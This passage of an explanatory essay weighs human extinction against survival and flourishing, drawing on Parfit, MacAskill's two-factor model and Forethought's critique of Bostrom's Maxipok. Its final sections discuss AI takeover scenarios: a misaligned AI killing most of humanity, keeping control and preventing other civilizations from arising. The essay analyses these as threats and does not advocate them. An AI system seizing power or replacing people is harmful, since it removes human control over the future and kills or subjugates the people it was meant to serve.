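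Protecting people alive today is also reason enough to spend a lot on preventing extinction. The US government uses about $10 million per life to estimate what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a disaster that killed everyone in the country, according to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

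### If preventing suffering comes first

For someone who prioritizes preventing suffering, a long future isn't automatically a benefit. More people, animals and digital minds could mean more victims, and a catastrophe with survivors could lead to more suffering than a quick extinction. This person might break the tie in the invented example the other way, because seven billion people would have to live through the aftermath.

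Parfit found this bleak view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thought our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. They might not choose to, just as people today could prevent most of the suffering in factory farms but haven't. His answer also covers only humans, while the largest s-risks involve digital minds.

Human extinction might not end suffering. Wild animals would probably survive a pandemic that killed every human. An AI that killed everyone could create minds that suffer, and no person would be left to object. Someone who cares most about suffering therefore needs to know what would follow extinction before judging it better or worse than survival.

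### If tiny probabilities should not decide

Very large numbers of future lives create a different problem. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. Funding a project that does this would then be better than saving nine million people for certain. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanaticism, and Pascal's mugging is an extreme example.

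Defenders of Parfit can answer that the probability of extinction from AI may not be tiny. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at about 1 in 260 by 2100. That is a good answer for a government deciding whether to take the danger seriously. It is less useful for judging a small donation or research project, whose chance of preventing extinction could still be one in a billion.

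One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on how good the future can be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, and calls it intuitive that no better future could justify giving this up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction. If such a society is close to the limit, adding trillions more happy people would make the future only slightly better.

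But it is hard to believe that the badness of suffering has a similar limit, because ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so filling them all with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of that would then make extinction preferable to survival. So someone who adopts a ceiling to avoid basing decisions on tiny probabilities can end up doing so anyway. Forethought presents this as a problem for the ceiling, not as an argument for extinction.

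In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay, one reader doubts that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people with such lives could choose to end them. The reader makes an exception for suffering deliberately created as a threat. Factory-farmed animals are another exception, and digital minds might be too, since their owners might not let them switch themselves off.

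The figure of 10¹⁶ lives may also be far too high. *Summary*, a digest of the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, points out that people who think the risk of extinction is high should expect a shorter future, which makes averting any one disaster less valuable. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would last another four centuries on average. At today's birth rate, about 50 billion more people would live in that time, which is about six times the present population but a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶.

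The best answer is that the risk might not stay that high. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's view that better defenses, space settlements and stable institutions could bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries. Even a 10% chance of such lasting safety would preserve a tenth of the larger figure in expectation. The case for Parfit's enormous gap therefore depends on both a moral view and a forecast about distant centuries.

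### MacAskill's two-factor model

MacAskill, who works at Forethought, thinks that the usual focus on survival neglects how good the future would be if humanity did survive. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) explains his model, in which the expected value of the future is the product of two numbers:

value = surviving × flourishing.

*Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a nearly worthless future this century. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be if humanity does avoid one, as a fraction of the best feasible future. To illustrate, MacAskill uses 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing, which are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08.

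If humanity were certain to survive, the value would rise to 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If humanity still had an 80% chance of survival but was certain to reach the best future if it survived, the value would rise to 0.80 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72. Failing to flourish therefore loses 36 times as much value as failing to survive. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

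The ratio is very sensitive to the two inputs.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Loss from not flourishing, relative to not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

Failing to flourish is the larger problem whenever the percentage for surviving is higher than the percentage for flourishing. MIRI's researchers, who think extinction is over 90% likely unless governments act, would put the chance of surviving below 10%. With flourishing at 50%, failing to survive would be at least nine times as large a problem as failing to flourish. MacAskill accepts that his argument doesn't work for people this pessimistic.

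One commenter thinks MacAskill is too optimistic about survival. They argue that nobody who looks closely can defend a risk of disaster below 10%, because the people who have studied AI alignment longest tend to be the most worried. Another commenter points out that MacAskill's 80% estimate already allows for a 20% risk. A third replies that people who find the danger unconvincing have less incentive to promote their views, so the pessimism of those who speak up is weaker evidence than it seems.

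The 10% for flourishing is even harder to check. In its more formal account, Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person considers possible. People who think extraordinarily good futures are possible will therefore give a world of ordinary happiness a low score. Someone who thinks ordinary happiness is 80% as good as things could get would find the two problems equally large.

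Forethought also argues that a world that narrowly escapes disaster is probably badly run and so less likely to flourish. In one example, a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a badly run one has a 38% risk. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, someone who learns they have just averted a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run one. A commenter objects that competition may cause both the danger and much of what makes a society good, as rivalry between companies and scientists has done in the past, so the worlds most in need of saving could be some of the best.

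MacAskill mainly doubts whether anyone knows how to improve the distant future. A government can stockpile masks against a pandemic, but it is much less clear what it should do to make civilization wiser in a thousand years. So he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

The model can also compare extinction with catastrophes that leave survivors. Suppose a war killed very few people but left the survivors under a permanent regime that cut flourishing from 10% to 5%. The war would do half as much long-term harm as extinction. Parfit's comparison leaves out such cases because it assumes that the survivors recover fully.

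### Are futures either excellent or worthless?

Bostrom proposed that people trying to do the most good should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule "Maxipok". In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, Forethought argues that Maxipok makes sense as a sole priority only if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless. If there are many futures in between, people could do a great deal of good by improving a future in which humanity would survive anyway.

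In the essay's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make civilization more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Bostrom's rule favors the government despite its lower expected value.

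The example works only if the danger is temporary. Suppose the 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it for good. Without the government, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries would be about 94% (0.99⁶), and creating the government would be the better choice.

Forethought considers three reasons to think that futures fall into two groups. The first is the ceiling on value. The second is that any reasonably good society might gradually discover what is right and do it. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any civilization that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this third reason, but notes that different groups might control different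 parts of space. If only some of them used their share in the best way, the total could fall anywhere between worthless and excellent.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* draws the opposite conclusion from dividing up space. With a huge number of independent groups, the good and bad ones would average out, so most futures would have a similar total value, and avoiding extinction before the division would be the most important task. This is a good objection if the groups are independent, but they might all inherit the same laws or copy the same AI systems.

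Owen Cotton-Barratt, another critic, thinks the essay argues against too strong a version of Bostrom's idea. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he points out that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. He also finds a weaker version of the two-group view plausible, in which most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave civilization less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those arrangements would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so people following Bostrom's rule would already try to prevent them.

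Much of this disagreement is about how much of the future's value must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent regime that destroys 95% of that value is one by Bostrom's definition, but a regime that destroys 30% probably isn't. Forethought's case for looking beyond existential risk is strongest if losses of around 30% are common and preventable. Another reader argues that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

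### When the cause of extinction survives

Forethought points out that human extinction caused by AI would not end the civilization that humans started, because the AI would still exist and might go on to settle other planets. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the Earth without a civilization, at least for a long time.

Whether that makes the extinction less bad depends partly on whether AI systems can have experiences, which nobody knows. If they can, and their lives go well, those lives might have much of the value Parfit feared losing. A commenter on MacAskill's post quotes an exchange between the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Peter Singer. Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would fight alongside aliens who wanted to replace humanity, even if the aliens would be happier on Earth. Singer answered that he would. Another commenter called this support for genocide, at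 least in theory.

A flourishing AI civilization could make the long-term loss from human extinction smaller, but on some moral views it would not make up for the killing. For someone who counts only people who will exist anyway, extinction by AI is as bad as any other extinction that kills eight billion people, because the happiness of the AIs that replaced them would not restore anything to the dead. Many others would think it wrong to kill those people whatever the benefit.

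Extinction by AI could also be worse than extinction by a pandemic. If only humans died out, Forethought's estimates imply about a 75% chance that another species or aliens would eventually replace us (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). An AI that felt nothing and spread through space could prevent that. Forethought accepts that an AI takeover could have negative value because it might displace aliens who would have used the same resources well.

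An AI takeover also undermines the contrast between Parfit's two wars. In his example, the 80 million survivors can rebuild. If an AI killed 99% of humanity and kept control, the survivors would not decide what happened next. They might live much as giant pandas do under human protection, a comparison Forethought uses for a misaligned AI that conserves humans in an otherwise nearly worthless future. Their survival would matter enormously to them and their descendants, but it would recover little of the future that made Parfit think extinction was so much worse, unless the AI later gave back some of its power.
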